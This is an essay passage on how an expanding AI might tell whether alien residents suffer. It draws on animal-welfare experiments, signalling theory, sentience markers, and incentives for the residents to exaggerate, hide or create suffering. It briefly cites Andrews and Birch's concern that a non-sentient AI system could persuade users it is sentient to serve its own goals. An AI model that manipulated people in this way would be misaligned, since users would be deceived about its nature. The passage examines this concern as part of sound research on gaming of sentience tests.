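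An AI that applied a rule learned on one world to another would be in the same position as the human listeners with the bonobos. Even the crocodiles' rule depends on a vertebrate voice. If aliens signal with light or by scraping plates together, no vocal tissue vibrates. Perhaps any vibrating organ becomes irregular when driven hard enough, and if so, roughness might show arousal in some aliens too. That is a guess from physics, and nobody has tested it outside animals on Earth. Alarm signals in invertebrates would be a somewhat better guide to what evolves independently of the vertebrate voice. For example, *Giant hornet (Vespa soror) attacks trigger frenetic antipredator signalling* reports that honeybee colonies signal frantically when giant hornets attack. But bees and vertebrates also share an ancestor, though a much older one than vertebrates share with each other.

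The AI would do better to work out the residents' displays from scratch. Filippi and colleagues needed a separate indicator of arousal for almost every species, such as secretions from an elephant's temporal glands or the position of a valve in an alligator's throat. They didn't claim that high arousal was equivalent across species. The AI could likewise record how residents call when they flee a fire or lose a limb, and look for the same features in calls near the works. It would still rely on its own judgment that fires and lost limbs are bad for them.

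Machine learning doesn't remove the need for known cases. Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, trained a program to sort the calls of seven hoofed species into positive and negative, and it was right 89% of the time. Always answering "negative" would have been right about 81% of the time, because that share of the test calls was negative. A fairer measure, which averages the program's accuracy on positive and negative calls, gives 84%, against 50% for guessing. The researchers could train the program only because they already knew the situation in which each animal had called. They also left out calls of distress and fear, the calls that would matter most here.

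### Distress that the AI overhears

Suppose the AI watches the planet for several years before it starts to dig, and learns which calls the residents make when they are hurt. Once the digging starts, these calls become four times as frequent nearby and stay at the same rate elsewhere. The residents don't know the AI exists and think the shaking comes from earthquakes.

These calls would be better evidence than a plea addressed to the AI, because the residents can't be calling to influence a listener they don't know about. The calls are signals to other residents but cues to the AI. In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance of hearing them if the residents felt no agony would be closer to 5% than to 40%.

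Eavesdropping of this kind is common in nature. Slocombe, Kaller and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzees Extract Social Information from Agonistic Screams*, played chimpanzees the sounds of unseen fights. The chimpanzees looked longer when the sequence of calls didn't fit the fighters' ranks, so they apparently used the screams to work out who was doing what to whom. They could do this only because they already knew the ranks.

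But overheard distress may still be meant to persuade somebody. *Correlates of social role and conflict severity*, a study of wild vervet monkeys, found that screams were noisier in severe fights than in mild ones, so they carry information about severity. It also proposes that the harsh sound both repels the attacker and attracts helpers. In earlier research in Kenya, mothers approached and threatened the opponent in 22% of the conflicts in which their young screamed, so a young monkey could gain by screaming more than the fight warranted. Monkeys can also take account of who is listening. In *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling*, Quintero, Touitou and colleagues (2022) found this in the alarm calls of wild mangabeys tested with snakes.

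The AI could allow for some of this by comparing calls from before and after the works began. If residents had always exaggerated to their neighbours, the exaggeration would be in both sets of recordings and wouldn't explain the increase. But the comparison would mislead the AI if the works gave residents a new reason to exaggerate, for instance if settlements had started sending food to whichever damaged village sounded worst off.

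Overheard calls, like the empty dwellings, lose their advantage as evidence once the residents know about the AI, and perhaps sooner. If the AI slows the works whenever the calls increase, residents will find that calling is followed by relief and may call more often, even without suspecting that anyone is listening. The AI could avoid this by never responding, but then it would leave the residents in agony to protect its evidence. The earlier recordings would keep their value if the residents hadn't noticed the AI when it made them.

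### When technology makes faking cheap

Todd and Miller limit their argument to aliens that haven't yet re-engineered their bodies and minds or built artificial intelligences. They also assume that any aliens able to contact humans would be far more advanced scientifically. This suggests that evolved safeguards are least likely to survive in the civilisations most able to send messages between stars. Aliens with simple tools, whom an expanding AI might meet on arrival, would be more likely to have kept theirs.

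Humans are already seeing how this can happen. Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain that the details of a sincere apology normally show that the writer understands the harm, and the effort shows that the writer values the relationship. A language model can now supply the details without the writer's effort. In experiments they cite, people found apologies less sincere and were less willing to forgive when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar did not have these effects, presumably because the writer had still done most of the thinking.

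A signal can still work after it becomes easier to send. Wojtowicz and DeDeo distinguish technology that removes the difference in what senders give up, which destroys the signal, from technology that reduces what everyone gives up in proportion, which leaves some of the difference. The day-long vigil shows both. A resident in agony gave up 10 baskets of harvest by attending and any other resident gave up 50, while a halt to the works was worth 30 baskets to each. Now suppose that the residents build harvesting machines that keep working while their owners are away.

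| Share of the harvest done by machines | Daily loss to a resident in agony | Daily loss to any other resident | Shortest vigil (in whole days) that only residents in agony would attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 baskets | 50 baskets | 1 day |
| Half | 5 baskets | 25 baskets | 2 days |
| Nine-tenths | 1 basket | 5 baskets | 7 days |
| All | 0 baskets | 0 baskets | No length would work |

With partial automation, the vigil can still be informative, but only if it lasts longer. An AI that didn't know about the machines would keep trusting a one-day vigil after it had stopped being informative. If it did know, it would have to let residents in agony wait a week before believing them.

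Automation also makes agreement among many reports weaker evidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that when many people each prove something about themselves, an observer can draw conclusions about the whole population, especially if they couldn't have coordinated. This is why it would be convincing if isolated settlements all named the same vibration frequency as the worse one. But residents with a planetary network and machines that write testimony could produce a million different but consistent accounts from a single script.

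If the residents could redesign their bodies, the AI couldn't rely on involuntary displays either. They might alter their skin to redden whenever the ground shook, whether or not the shaking hurt. The AI would find a real reflex and no sign of acting. The residents could just as easily hide pain by removing an old reflex. They might also try to build a display that appeared only when they were in agony, but the AI would have to understand their nervous systems well enough to tell it from a copy.

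Displays that use a lot of energy or material would probably stay hard to fake the longest, since even an advanced civilisation has limited supplies of both. But aliens who felt no pain could still make such displays, for example by burning a harvest.

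## Can an honest signal show that an alien suffers, or only that it wants something?

An honest signal can show that an alien wants something and how much it will give up to get it. It can't show on its own that the alien suffers, because a signal can track a state that the sender doesn't feel. To find out whether the residents suffer, the AI would need other evidence, mainly about how their bodies produce their behaviour. On some moral views, though, a strong preference would be reason enough to stop the works.

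Some honest signals come from senders that almost nobody thinks have feelings. When caterpillars eat maize, the plant releases scents that attract wasps, which attack the caterpillars. The scent is an honest signal of need if healthy plants don't release it. Similarly, a company may offer a bank an interest rate so high that only a company close to ruin would agree to it. The offer is good evidence that the company needs money, but even if its staff are frightened, the company itself has no feelings.

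### Four claims between a display and suffering

Suppose the residents turn red when the ground shakes. To conclude that they are suffering, the AI would have to establish four claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The display tracks a state | Residents show it when they are in that state and not otherwise, even when they would gain by faking it | The state might be harmless, such as noticing that the ground is moving |
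| The state matters to the resident | Residents give up things they value to escape it | They might avoid it without feeling it, as a sleeper rolls away from a draught |
| The resident feels the state | The behaviour comes from processes like those that go with experience in known cases | The experience might be neutral, like hearing a hum |
| The feeling is bad | The feeling itself, and not some separate process, makes residents want to escape | How bad it is |

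Signaling theory helps with the display, and a sufficiently costly display also shows that the state matters. Improving that evidence soon stops helping. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the redness tracks an effect of the vibration. If it does, the AI is 90% sure that the effect matters to the residents. If it matters, the AI gives even odds that they feel it, and if they feel it, it is 80% sure that it feels bad. The probability that they are suffering is then

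0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34.

If the AI became certain that the display was honest, the probability would rise only to 0.36. If it instead became 75% sure that residents feel the effect, the probability would rise to 0.51.

It is hard to find out whether residents feel the effect, because even people do many things both with and without awareness. *Animal welfare with and without consciousness*, by the zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins (2017), gives the examples of breathing and of playing an instrument, which takes conscious effort at first and later becomes automatic. Emotional reactions can also happen without awareness. *Through animal eyes* (Dawkins, 2006) describes an experiment in which people who couldn't read Chinese guessed whether characters meant something good or bad. The researchers also flashed a happy or an angry face for four thousandths of a second. The faces swayed people's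 guesses, although nobody knew they had seen one.

An animal that behaves like a frightened person might feel fear, or it might be reacting as people do to things they are unaware of. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux came to regret calling the brain circuits that detect threats a "fear system", because people assumed that these circuits produced conscious fear. An AI that translated an alien word as "agony" could mislead itself in the same way.

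### What a price shows

Dawkins looked for ways to find out what animals want. *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977) describes early experiments in which hens with continuous access to a battery cage and a large pen showed no preference between them. Hens that had to choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run clearly preferred the run, though their earlier experience strongly influenced the choice.

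A simple choice doesn't show how much a hen cares, so later experiments made her give up one thing to get another. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that hens preferred large cages to small ones and litter floors to wire ones. To reach litter, they would enter cages so small that they could hardly turn around.

Two other experiments, both preliminary, tested whether litter is a necessity in the economist's sense, something people keep buying even when money is short. One varied how hungry hens were when they chose between food and litter, and the other varied how much time they had to spend. Neither gave any sign that hens treat litter as a necessity. Hens would give up space to get it, but there was apparently a limit to what they would give up.

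What an animal will give up for something is useful evidence because a misleading choice would leave the animal worse off. A chick that exaggerates its hunger may get more food, but a hen that chose housing she didn't want would have to live in it. She also isn't trying to convince anyone, so her choice is a cue rather than a signal. The residents' choices would be equally good evidence only while they didn't expect the AI to act on them.

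Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, made the stronger claim that how much an animal will do or give up to get something indicates how it feels. If an animal keeps working for something even as it becomes harder to get, she argued, withholding it is very likely to cause suffering. By 2006 she was writing that choice does not guarantee sentience, since plants "choose" to grow towards light, though she still firmly believed that many animals are sentient.

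Researchers can infer what an animal feels from how much it will give up to get something only by making an assumption. In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, a study of captive mink, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough state theirs openly. Feelings motivate human behaviour, so *if* other animals are similar, their preferences will reveal what gives them pleasure. This assumption is reasonable for mink, which are mammals, but it would be much weaker for aliens, which share no ancestors with humans.

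Even if the assumption holds, the amount residents would give up for something shows how strongly they want it, but not why. Suppose they would give up 30 baskets of harvest to be rid of a painful hum and 50 to keep the works away from a shrine. The larger amount doesn't mean that losing the shrine would hurt them more than the hum does. They might care about the shrine for the sake of their ancestors or descendants and expect to feel very little themselves if it were lost.

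Researchers also disagree about how to measure the strength of a preference. A common measure is how much less an animal consumes when it has to work harder for each unit. Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, object that this ignores how much work the animal does to keep its consumption up. If a hen eats the same amount after the number of pecks required for each portion doubles, it gets the same score whether that number rose from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200.

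### Weighing a shock against a shelter

An animal that pulls away from something harmful may be acting by reflex, with no decision and perhaps no feeling. Researchers test for this by making the animal give up something valuable to escape. If its response depends on how valuable that thing is, the response isn't a simple reflex.

*Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments on hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and are in great danger outside them. Researchers gave the crabs electric shocks inside their shells, raising the voltage each time. Crabs in a preferred type of shell left at 17.7 volts on average, and crabs in a less preferred type left at about 15 volts.

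In another experiment, the voltage rose by 1 volt every ten seconds until the crab left its shell or the shocks reached 25 volts. In plain water, 95% of the crabs left. In water that smelled of a harmless animal, 80% left, and in water that smelled of a predator, only 41% did. The crabs seem to have weighed the shocks against the danger of leaving.

Shocks also had lasting effects. In an experiment with weaker shocks, most crabs stayed in their shells. When the researchers offered them a new shell, the shocked crabs approached it sooner and inspected it less before moving in. Another study found similar changes a day after the shocks. Elwood and Appel reported that some of the crabs that left attacked the old shell as they would in a fight over shells.

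Insects can make similar trade-offs. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let 41 bees forage one at a time among four feeders the bees could tell apart by colour. Two feeders held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. After a session with no heat, the researchers heated the first two feeders to 55 °C.

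When all four feeders held equally sweet solutions, the bees' share of feeding at the first pair fell from 50% to 30% once it was hot. When the cool feeders held weaker solutions, bees fed more often at the hot ones. The statistical evidence for this trade-off was modest, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 4% of the time. Landings without feeding were less than half as frequent on the bees' last trip as on their first. The bees had apparently learned what the colours meant, so they were deciding from memory and not just reacting to heat under their feet.

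Both Elwood and Gibbons et al. agree that such trade-offs are consistent with pain but don't prove it. They favour precaution anyway because of the consequences of being wrong. The experiments do show that a harmful stimulus matters to the animal and that its nervous system weighs it against other things.

Some researchers think that making trade-offs is itself a sign of feeling. To weigh a shock against a shell, an animal needs a common scale, and in people pleasantness and unpleasantness seem to provide one. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* describes work by Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch on the role of feeling in resolving such trade-offs.

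But an animal may be able to compare options on a common scale without feeling anything. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, it eats less of a food when that food is more dilute, and its choices are as consistent as those of an ideal consumer in economics. Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) found in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* that the worm also seems to value food less when it takes more effort to get.

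In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) counts adult insects and crabs as "sentience candidates", meaning that the evidence makes their sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. He places nematodes a level lower, among animals that deserve further investigation. If he is right to rank them lower, consistent trade-offs are weak evidence of feeling, since a nematode with 302 nerve cells makes them when choosing which bacteria to eat. The alternative is that the worm feels something when it makes these choices.

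### Chickens that choose a painkiller

An animal's use of a painkiller is more specific evidence than how much it will give up to get something, because it shows something about what the animal is trying to escape. Many broilers (chickens bred for meat) grow up lame. *Self-selection of analgesic drugs by broiler chickens* (2018) cites a survey in which 90% of intensively reared birds had a detectable abnormality in the way they walked, severe enough in 26% to compromise their welfare. People assumed that lameness hurt, but there was little direct evidence.

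*Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* reports that lame birds crossed an obstacle course in about 34 seconds without the painkiller carprofen and 18 seconds with it. Birds that were not lame took about 11 seconds with or without the drug.

Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, trained lame and sound birds to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained carprofen, and then offered both at once. Lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer they were, the larger its share of their diet. If the drugged feed had simply tasted better or been pleasant to take, the sound birds should have eaten just as much of it.

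Danbury and colleagues' result is probably the best evidence of pain among these experiments, but it doesn't prove that the birds felt any. Dawkins points out that a sceptic could still say that the lameness activates the birds' pain fibres, and that the birds are built to reduce this activity without feeling anything. Chickens can also get enough protein by choosing among two or three foods that are each inadequate alone, and few people would take that as evidence that an inadequate diet hurts. Carprofen also reduces inflammation, so the birds might have learned that one feed made it easier to walk.

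A failure to choose the drug would be just as hard to interpret. *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens* (2008) found no evidence that young hens with trimmed beaks ate more carprofen than hens with intact ones. The trimmed birds may have felt no lasting pain, but the researchers concluded instead that carprofen does not affect the kind of pain that cut nerves might cause. They also noted that they had trimmed the beaks only lightly.

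An AI that offered the residents a painkiller would face both problems. It wouldn't know which chemicals relieve pain in an alien body, so it could learn little from a refusal. If residents near the works took a drug that residents elsewhere ignored, that would be good evidence that the vibration was doing something to them that they wanted to stop. Their behaviour would be harder to interpret if they knew why the AI was offering the drug, which also complicates using offers of relief as a test in bargaining.

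### Markers that the residents have studied

Unlike hens and hermit crabs, the residents might know what scientists count as evidence of pain. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised this problem for language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about what people find convincing when others describe their feelings. In an essay quoted by the London School of Economics, they point out that a system that wasn't sentient could still have goals it would serve by persuading users that it was.

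Researchers detect sentience through markers, such as wound-tending or trade-offs, which are a small sample of what sentience does. Birch's gaming problem arises when a system reproduces that sample because people treat it as evidence, without being sentient. The system needn't intend to deceive anyone. Birch's example is a robotic patient at Imperial College London that displays human expressions of pain in response to pressure, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. A visitor who knew nothing about the project might think someone was torturing the robot.

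He compares gaming with greenwashing. He once looked for investment funds that excluded companies with large fossil fuel reserves, and found oil companies among the funds' biggest holdings, because the companies had learned how to meet the criteria. A company that meets every criterion may even be less likely to be green, since an honest one would probably miss a few.

The same can be true of the residents. Suppose the AI looks for five markers and starts from even odds that the residents are sentient. Each marker has a 70% chance of appearing in a sentient species and a 30% chance in one that isn't, independently of the others. If nobody could have gamed the list, finding all five would make the AI 99% sure that the residents were sentient. Now suppose there is a 10% chance, whether or not they are sentient, that they have obtained the list and will display everything on it. The calculation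 becomes:

| Markers found | Probability of sentience if gaming is impossible | Probability of sentience if there is a 10% chance of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five | 93% | 93% |
| All five | 99% | 71% |

A perfect score is now weaker evidence than a near-perfect one. This wouldn't last, because residents who understood the calculation would leave one marker out.

Residents could learn which markers matter by intercepting the AI's records, or just by watching what makes it pause. People can already fake pain well enough to fool most observers, using only their ordinary experience of what pain looks like.

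Other evidence would be much harder for the residents to game. The AI could rely on what it observed before the residents knew it was there. It could also study the other animals on the planet, which are unlikely to know anything about its criteria. If the residents' closest animal relatives guard their wounds, give up food to escape the vibration, and seek out a painkiller when lame, the residents probably inherited similar capacities from a common ancestor. People use the same reasoning to infer from their own capacities that other mammals have similar ones. The inference would fail if the residents had redesigned their own nervous systems.

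### Looking for deeper markers

One response to gaming is to keep the subject ignorant. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing whether an AI system easily grasps ideas that come naturally to conscious beings, such as ghosts, reincarnation or two people swapping bodies. Schneider suggested "boxing" the system first, so that it couldn't have read about these ideas. Birch objects that a language model learns nearly everything it can do from human writing, so a properly boxed one would have no chance of passing.

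That objection doesn't apply to aliens. The residents' intelligence doesn't depend on the AI's records, so a settlement that had never heard of the AI would be as capable as any other. If its oldest stories were full of ghosts and swapped bodies, that would be some evidence of consciousness by Schneider and Turner's reasoning. The stories still would not show whether the vibration hurts, and their absence would not rule out consciousness, because a conscious species might never have thought of ghosts.

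Birch proposes looking below behaviour for "deep computational markers", features of how a system processes information that it can't easily game. Theories of human consciousness suggest some possible markers. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. If a language model had developed a similar mechanism in training without its designers intending it, Birch would regard the model as a sentience candidate.

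He wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet tell which algorithms a language model had learned, though he called this a technical problem rather than one of principle. An alien nervous system, if the residents have anything we would call one, adds a second difficulty, because the AI would have to know which features of that system matter, and the theories it could use to decide come from studying humans. Even among mammals, similar behaviour can rest on different wiring. Dawkins notes that rats and people both learn to link a response with a taste, but that people and other primates process what a taste is separately from how pleasant it is, and rodents don't. An alien with nothing like a global workspace might be conscious in some other way.

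The residents could be made of different materials as well as wired differently. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* argues that the universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species made of substantially different materials, and that some of those unlike us in material are conscious. If so, consciousness doesn't depend on one kind of material. The AI then shouldn't dismiss the residents for lacking neurons, but this wouldn't show it what to look for.

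The AI could make some progress by asking residents questions they have no reason to answer falsely. It might flash faint lights at them, ask which ones they noticed, and record what happened inside them each time. If noticed lights set off a process that unnoticed lights didn't, the AI could check whether the vibration sets off the same process. Researchers use a similar method to compare conscious and unconscious perception in people.

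The result would show that information about the vibration reaches whatever part of a resident can report it. The philosopher David Chalmers objects that theories of consciousness often explain only this ability to report, and not why there is any experience. Someone who accepts global workspace theory would reply that being conscious consists of broadcasting information in this way. On that view, residents who tried to fake the marker by building a working copy of it into their brains would become conscious, while someone who rejects the theory would think they had only made the fake more convincing.

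### Giving aliens the benefit of the doubt

Some philosophers think the AI should start by presuming that the residents are conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that if aliens as behaviourally sophisticated as we are had no consciousness, humans would be inexplicably lucky to have it. They drop this presumption for "consciousness mimics", entities designed to copy the superficial features that people associate with consciousness.

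The residents evolved on their own, but might then have copied displays that they knew the AI would recognise. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) call mimics that began evolving independently "an intermediate case". It seems reasonable to keep presuming that such residents are conscious, because learning to imitate a scream doesn't remove a capacity they already had. It also seems reasonable to stop treating the scream as evidence. Presuming that they are conscious doesn't establish that the vibration feels like anything to them, or that it feels bad.

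*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a mimic matched a conscious being on every empirical measure, it would be inconsistent to attribute consciousness to one and not the other. This argument doesn't apply to gamed markers, which match only on the measures someone thought to check. How the markers arose is also evidence, so a species that started limping a week after reading the AI's criteria doesn't match one that always limped. The paper also concedes that an unconscious simulation might be an equally good explanation, depending on what one already believes about consciousness.

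*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) draws on Wittgenstein's suspicion of a purely private inner world to reject an assumption behind much of this worry, that whether an extraterrestrial is conscious is a fact that might stay hidden from us forever. If this is right, an AI that had lived alongside the residents and learned everything about how they behave would have no further fact to find. But a plea from strangers on the first day of digging would still be nearly as uncertain as before, because the AI would not yet have learned how they behave.

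### When a preference is enough

Whether an alien suffers or only wants something matters less if moral standing doesn't depend on feeling. Dawkins argues that scientists can define an animal's welfare by its health and what it wants, without settling whether it is conscious. Her definition is meant to let research proceed and isn't a theory of what people owe animals. But some moral theories, such as preference utilitarianism, do judge acts by how far they satisfy preferences, and some versions don't require those preferences to be felt.

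On such a view, what matters is how much the residents want the works to stop, and they show this by burning their harvest. The AI doesn't need to ask whether they are in agony. Residents who feel nothing from the vibration but want their planet left alone would have the same kind of claim, with a weight that depended on how strongly they wanted it. They would also have less reason to claim an agony they didn't feel, although they would still have a reason to overstate how much they cared.

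One objection is that nematodes also have preferences, at least in the sense that they make consistent trade-offs to get food. Companies have preferences in a way too. If any consistent pattern of choice creates a moral claim, the AI would owe something to the worms in every handful of soil. Someone who thinks this absurd could say that only the preferences of sentient beings count, but then the AI still has to ask whether the residents feel anything.

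Another restriction is to count only preferences that a being can reflect on and give reasons for. The residents have these, since they can explain why they want the planet left alone and argue with one another about it. This seems to be the best version of the reply, because it excludes worms and lets the AI act on evidence it can get. But it would also exclude human babies, whose distress most people take as seriously as anyone's. A theory that gave weight to both felt distress and considered preferences would avoid that result, but then the AI could learn only part of what it owes the residents from a display that shows only a preference.

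The two kinds of claim can also call for different responses. Suppose the residents agree to put up with the vibration in return for 30 baskets of food each. If only their preferences count, the AI can give them the food and carry on. If the vibration causes them agony, the agreement is much less reassuring, because hungry people accept terrible bargains. The amount they accept would reflect how poor they were as much as how badly they wanted the shaking to stop.

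## What would aliens gain by exaggerating, hiding or creating suffering before an expanding AI?

Aliens would gain by exaggerating their suffering if the AI made concessions to those who reported it, and by hiding it if the AI took advantage of weakness. They could also gain by creating suffering if the AI would give them something in return for ending it. Their motives would therefore depend largely on how they expected the AI to respond.

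### An unequal meeting

The AI would probably be much stronger than the residents, because civilizations would start at different times on different planets and one could have an enormous head start. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about a million years. It could have done so 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

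*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021) estimates how far an expanding civilization might spread. In its model, "grabby" civilizations expand at a common speed until they meet one another, and no new civilization like ours arises in the space they hold. Each eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. "Quiet" civilizations, which don't expand this way, could be far more common. If one in ten thousand of them turned grabby, and quiet ones lasted a million years on average, the model's figures imply about one living quiet civilization per thousand galaxies. A single grabby civilization would then encounter roughly 100 to 30,000 of them.

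These numbers are very rough because the researchers fitted the model to Earth's history and an apparently empty sky. If they are roughly right, an expanding AI could hear pleas like the residents' many times, and its answer to one group might affect what other groups try. The residents might also know very little about the AI. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry could spread through space inconspicuously, so the residents might not notice the AI until it starts digging.

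### Exaggerating

Aliens have the strongest incentive to exaggerate when the AI concedes more the more suffering they report, as it did when it believed exact figures for distress. If it stopped the works only when reported distress passed 60 out of 100, only residents whose true distress was 60 or lower would gain by lying.

Residents could also claim such intense suffering that the AI would stop even if it thought the claim was almost certainly false. Suppose the AI would lose 24 units by stopping the works, and counts the agony of the whole population as a loss of 40. It should stop if it thinks agony is more than 60% likely. At even odds it would carry on, because the expected loss is only 20. Now the residents say that their species feels pain a hundred times as intensely as the AI had assumed. The AI is 99% sure that this is false, but a 1% chance of losing 4,000 is an expected loss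 of 40, so it stops. To avoid this, the AI would have to lower its confidence in a claim at least in proportion to the claim's size.

The AI couldn't simply dismiss such claims, because some might be true. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss digital minds that could have "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence", either because there are vast numbers of copies or because individual minds have an unusual capacity to benefit. They warn that ignoring these claims could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

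An expanding AI would face the same dilemma with the residents. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that the amount of conscious experience can grow with the number of minds, how often each mind repeats an experience, and how long the experience lasts. A population with computers could exaggerate any of these, since saying "a billion of our digital citizens are in agony" takes no more effort than saying "we are in agony".

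### Hiding

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Kent (2011) sets out the case for silence. Inhabited planets are valuable and very far apart, so others may never find one unless its inhabitants advertise it. A species that would probably lose a fight does best to avoid being noticed. Silence could become common even if no species reasoned this way, because those that happen to be timid or incurious would also survive more often than noisy ones.

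Kent concedes that attacking a conspicuous planet could make the attacker conspicuous too. If that risk deterred every attacker, conspicuous species would be safe, contrary to his argument. He settles for the weaker hypothesis that selection has made conspicuous species much rarer, and admits that even this may be wrong.

Once the AI had arrived, the residents could no longer hide their existence, but they could still hide their weakness. Kent observes that aggressors may not care whether a weaker group has peaceful intentions, and that great empires take even unpromising territories because conquest requires so little of their resources. Suppose that relief from the vibration would benefit the residents by 20 units and an attack would harm them by 100. If a plea had an even chance of bringing relief, they would do better to keep quiet if they thought it had more than a 10% chance of bringing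 an attack.

The more frightening the AI was, the less it could conclude from silence. In the first example of a report of agony, where 80% of residents in agony would speak up, hearing nothing would lower the probability of agony from 50% to 17%. If fear reduced the share who would speak up to 10%, hearing nothing would lower the probability only to 49%.

The residents might gain little by hiding their suffering to look tough if the AI is overwhelmingly strong, since it could take the site anyway. Hiding it makes more sense if the AI doesn't know how much it would lose in a fight, or if an enemy could use knowledge of what hurts them. Residents who say that a certain vibration causes them agony are also telling the AI how to torture them.

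Broadcasting a plea might be more dangerous than sending it privately. Kent argues that even a species that wants to avoid attention might destroy its noisy neighbours, because they could draw predators to the area. An AI that feared rivals might have the same reason to destroy a planet that broadcast its distress.

### Creating suffering to end it for a price

Some biologists have studied self-harm as a form of blackmail, in which a sender harms itself until help arrives, a case that Bergstrom and Lachmann left out. According to *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?* (Bergstrom and Bergstrom, 2000), Zahavi proposed that a chick might scream until its parent fed it, because the noise would attract predators and the parent would risk losing the chick. In Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman's 1991 genetic model of this idea, offspring handicap themselves so that they need more food to have the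 same chance of survival, and this behaviour spreads under some conditions.

Bergstrom and Bergstrom work with a simpler case, in which a lamb wants to keep nursing after its mother would rather save her strength for the next lamb. To use invented numbers, early weaning gives the lamb and its future sibling each a 60% chance of survival, while late weaning gives the lamb 75% and the sibling 40%. Early weaning is better for the ewe, who ends up with 1.2 surviving lambs on average instead of 1.15. But evolution leads the lamb to count a full sibling's survival at only half its own, so late weaning is worth 0.95 to the lamb and early weaning 0.9.

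Suppose that if its mother refuses to nurse it, the lamb bleats until a wolf eats it. Early weaning would now leave her with only 0.6 surviving lambs, so she gives in.

This threat wouldn't work for a lamb that reasoned about its own interests. Its mother would know that once she had refused, calling the wolf would only make things worse for the lamb. Bergstrom and Bergstrom describe how the economist Arthur Robson, as a child, threatened to hold his breath until his mother bought him an ice cream. She refused, and he survived. But a lamb that bleats by instinct will carry out the threat whether or not it makes sense to. The instinct can persist because when mothers give in, the lambs never have to act on it.

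Bergstrom and Bergstrom found that a gene for refusing blackmail can spread if the same gene controls both how a sheep behaves as a lamb and how it treats its own lambs. Mothers who carry it lose some lambs to wolves, but only lambs that lack the gene. The residents and the AI share no genes, so this limit on blackmail wouldn't apply to them.

Intelligent aliens could make their threats credible without relying on instinct. Residents who had never noticed the vibration might irreversibly alter their nerves so that it caused them agony. Or they might run a billion copies of a mind in pain and offer to switch them off when the works stopped. Their reports of suffering would be true, and even the most thorough investigation would confirm them.

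### Hunger strikes

People have used their own suffering in a similar way, often for causes that are now widely accepted. *When Costs are Benefits* (Biggs, 2014) studies protesters who seek out suffering or inflict it on themselves. In 1930, Indian protesters against the British salt tax marched on the Dharasana salt works knowing that police would beat them, and didn't raise an arm to fend off the blows. In 1929, the prisoner Jatin Das starved himself to death over 63 days, demanding special status for political prisoners. He persisted even though the government made concessions and offered him bail.

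Biggs distinguishes these acts from coercion. Workers on strike win by costing their employer money, and would happily let a rich supporter replace their lost wages. A hunger striker communicates through suffering, which works by changing what other people believe and feel. In the American South, each side had arguments about segregation, and outsiders couldn't tell from them how much it deprived Black people. Protesters who chose jail over a fine for trying to buy lunch gave credible evidence of how much it mattered to them.

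Evidence of this kind works only on an audience that cares. Biggs notes that Gandhi faced a government that ultimately answered to voters with a free press. He cites the historian D. A. Low's judgement that the Dutch would almost certainly have exiled Gandhi from Indonesia for life, and the French would very probably have killed him in Vietnam. In a research plan, *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, Biggs proposes to test whether prisoners strike less when the government is executing prisoners. One reason they might is that such a government has shown that it doesn't mind their deaths.

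A government that does mind hunger strikers dying may encourage further strikes by giving in. Biggs estimates that at least 10,000 Irish Republicans went on hunger strike between 1916 and 1923. Only six died, and in the vast majority of strikes one side backed down. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that strikes forced the release of prisoners in 1923, and that this success helped set off a mass strike months later. The British government had earlier tried to avoid both deaths and concessions with the "Cat and Mouse" Act of 1913, which let it release starving suffragettes and rearrest them once they had recovered.

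An AI could believe such a protest completely and still not know whether to give way. Suppose the residents have deliberately made themselves suffer, and that by stopping the works the AI would lose 24 but prevent a loss of 40. In this case alone, stopping is better by 16. But suppose other populations copy the residents, and each suffers a loss of 10 before the AI gives way and loses another 24. Each imitator then adds a loss of 34, so the AI does worse by stopping if it expects even one imitator for every two times it gives way. However, refusing can deter only those who hear of it, so if no one else is watching, letting the residents suffer deters nobody.

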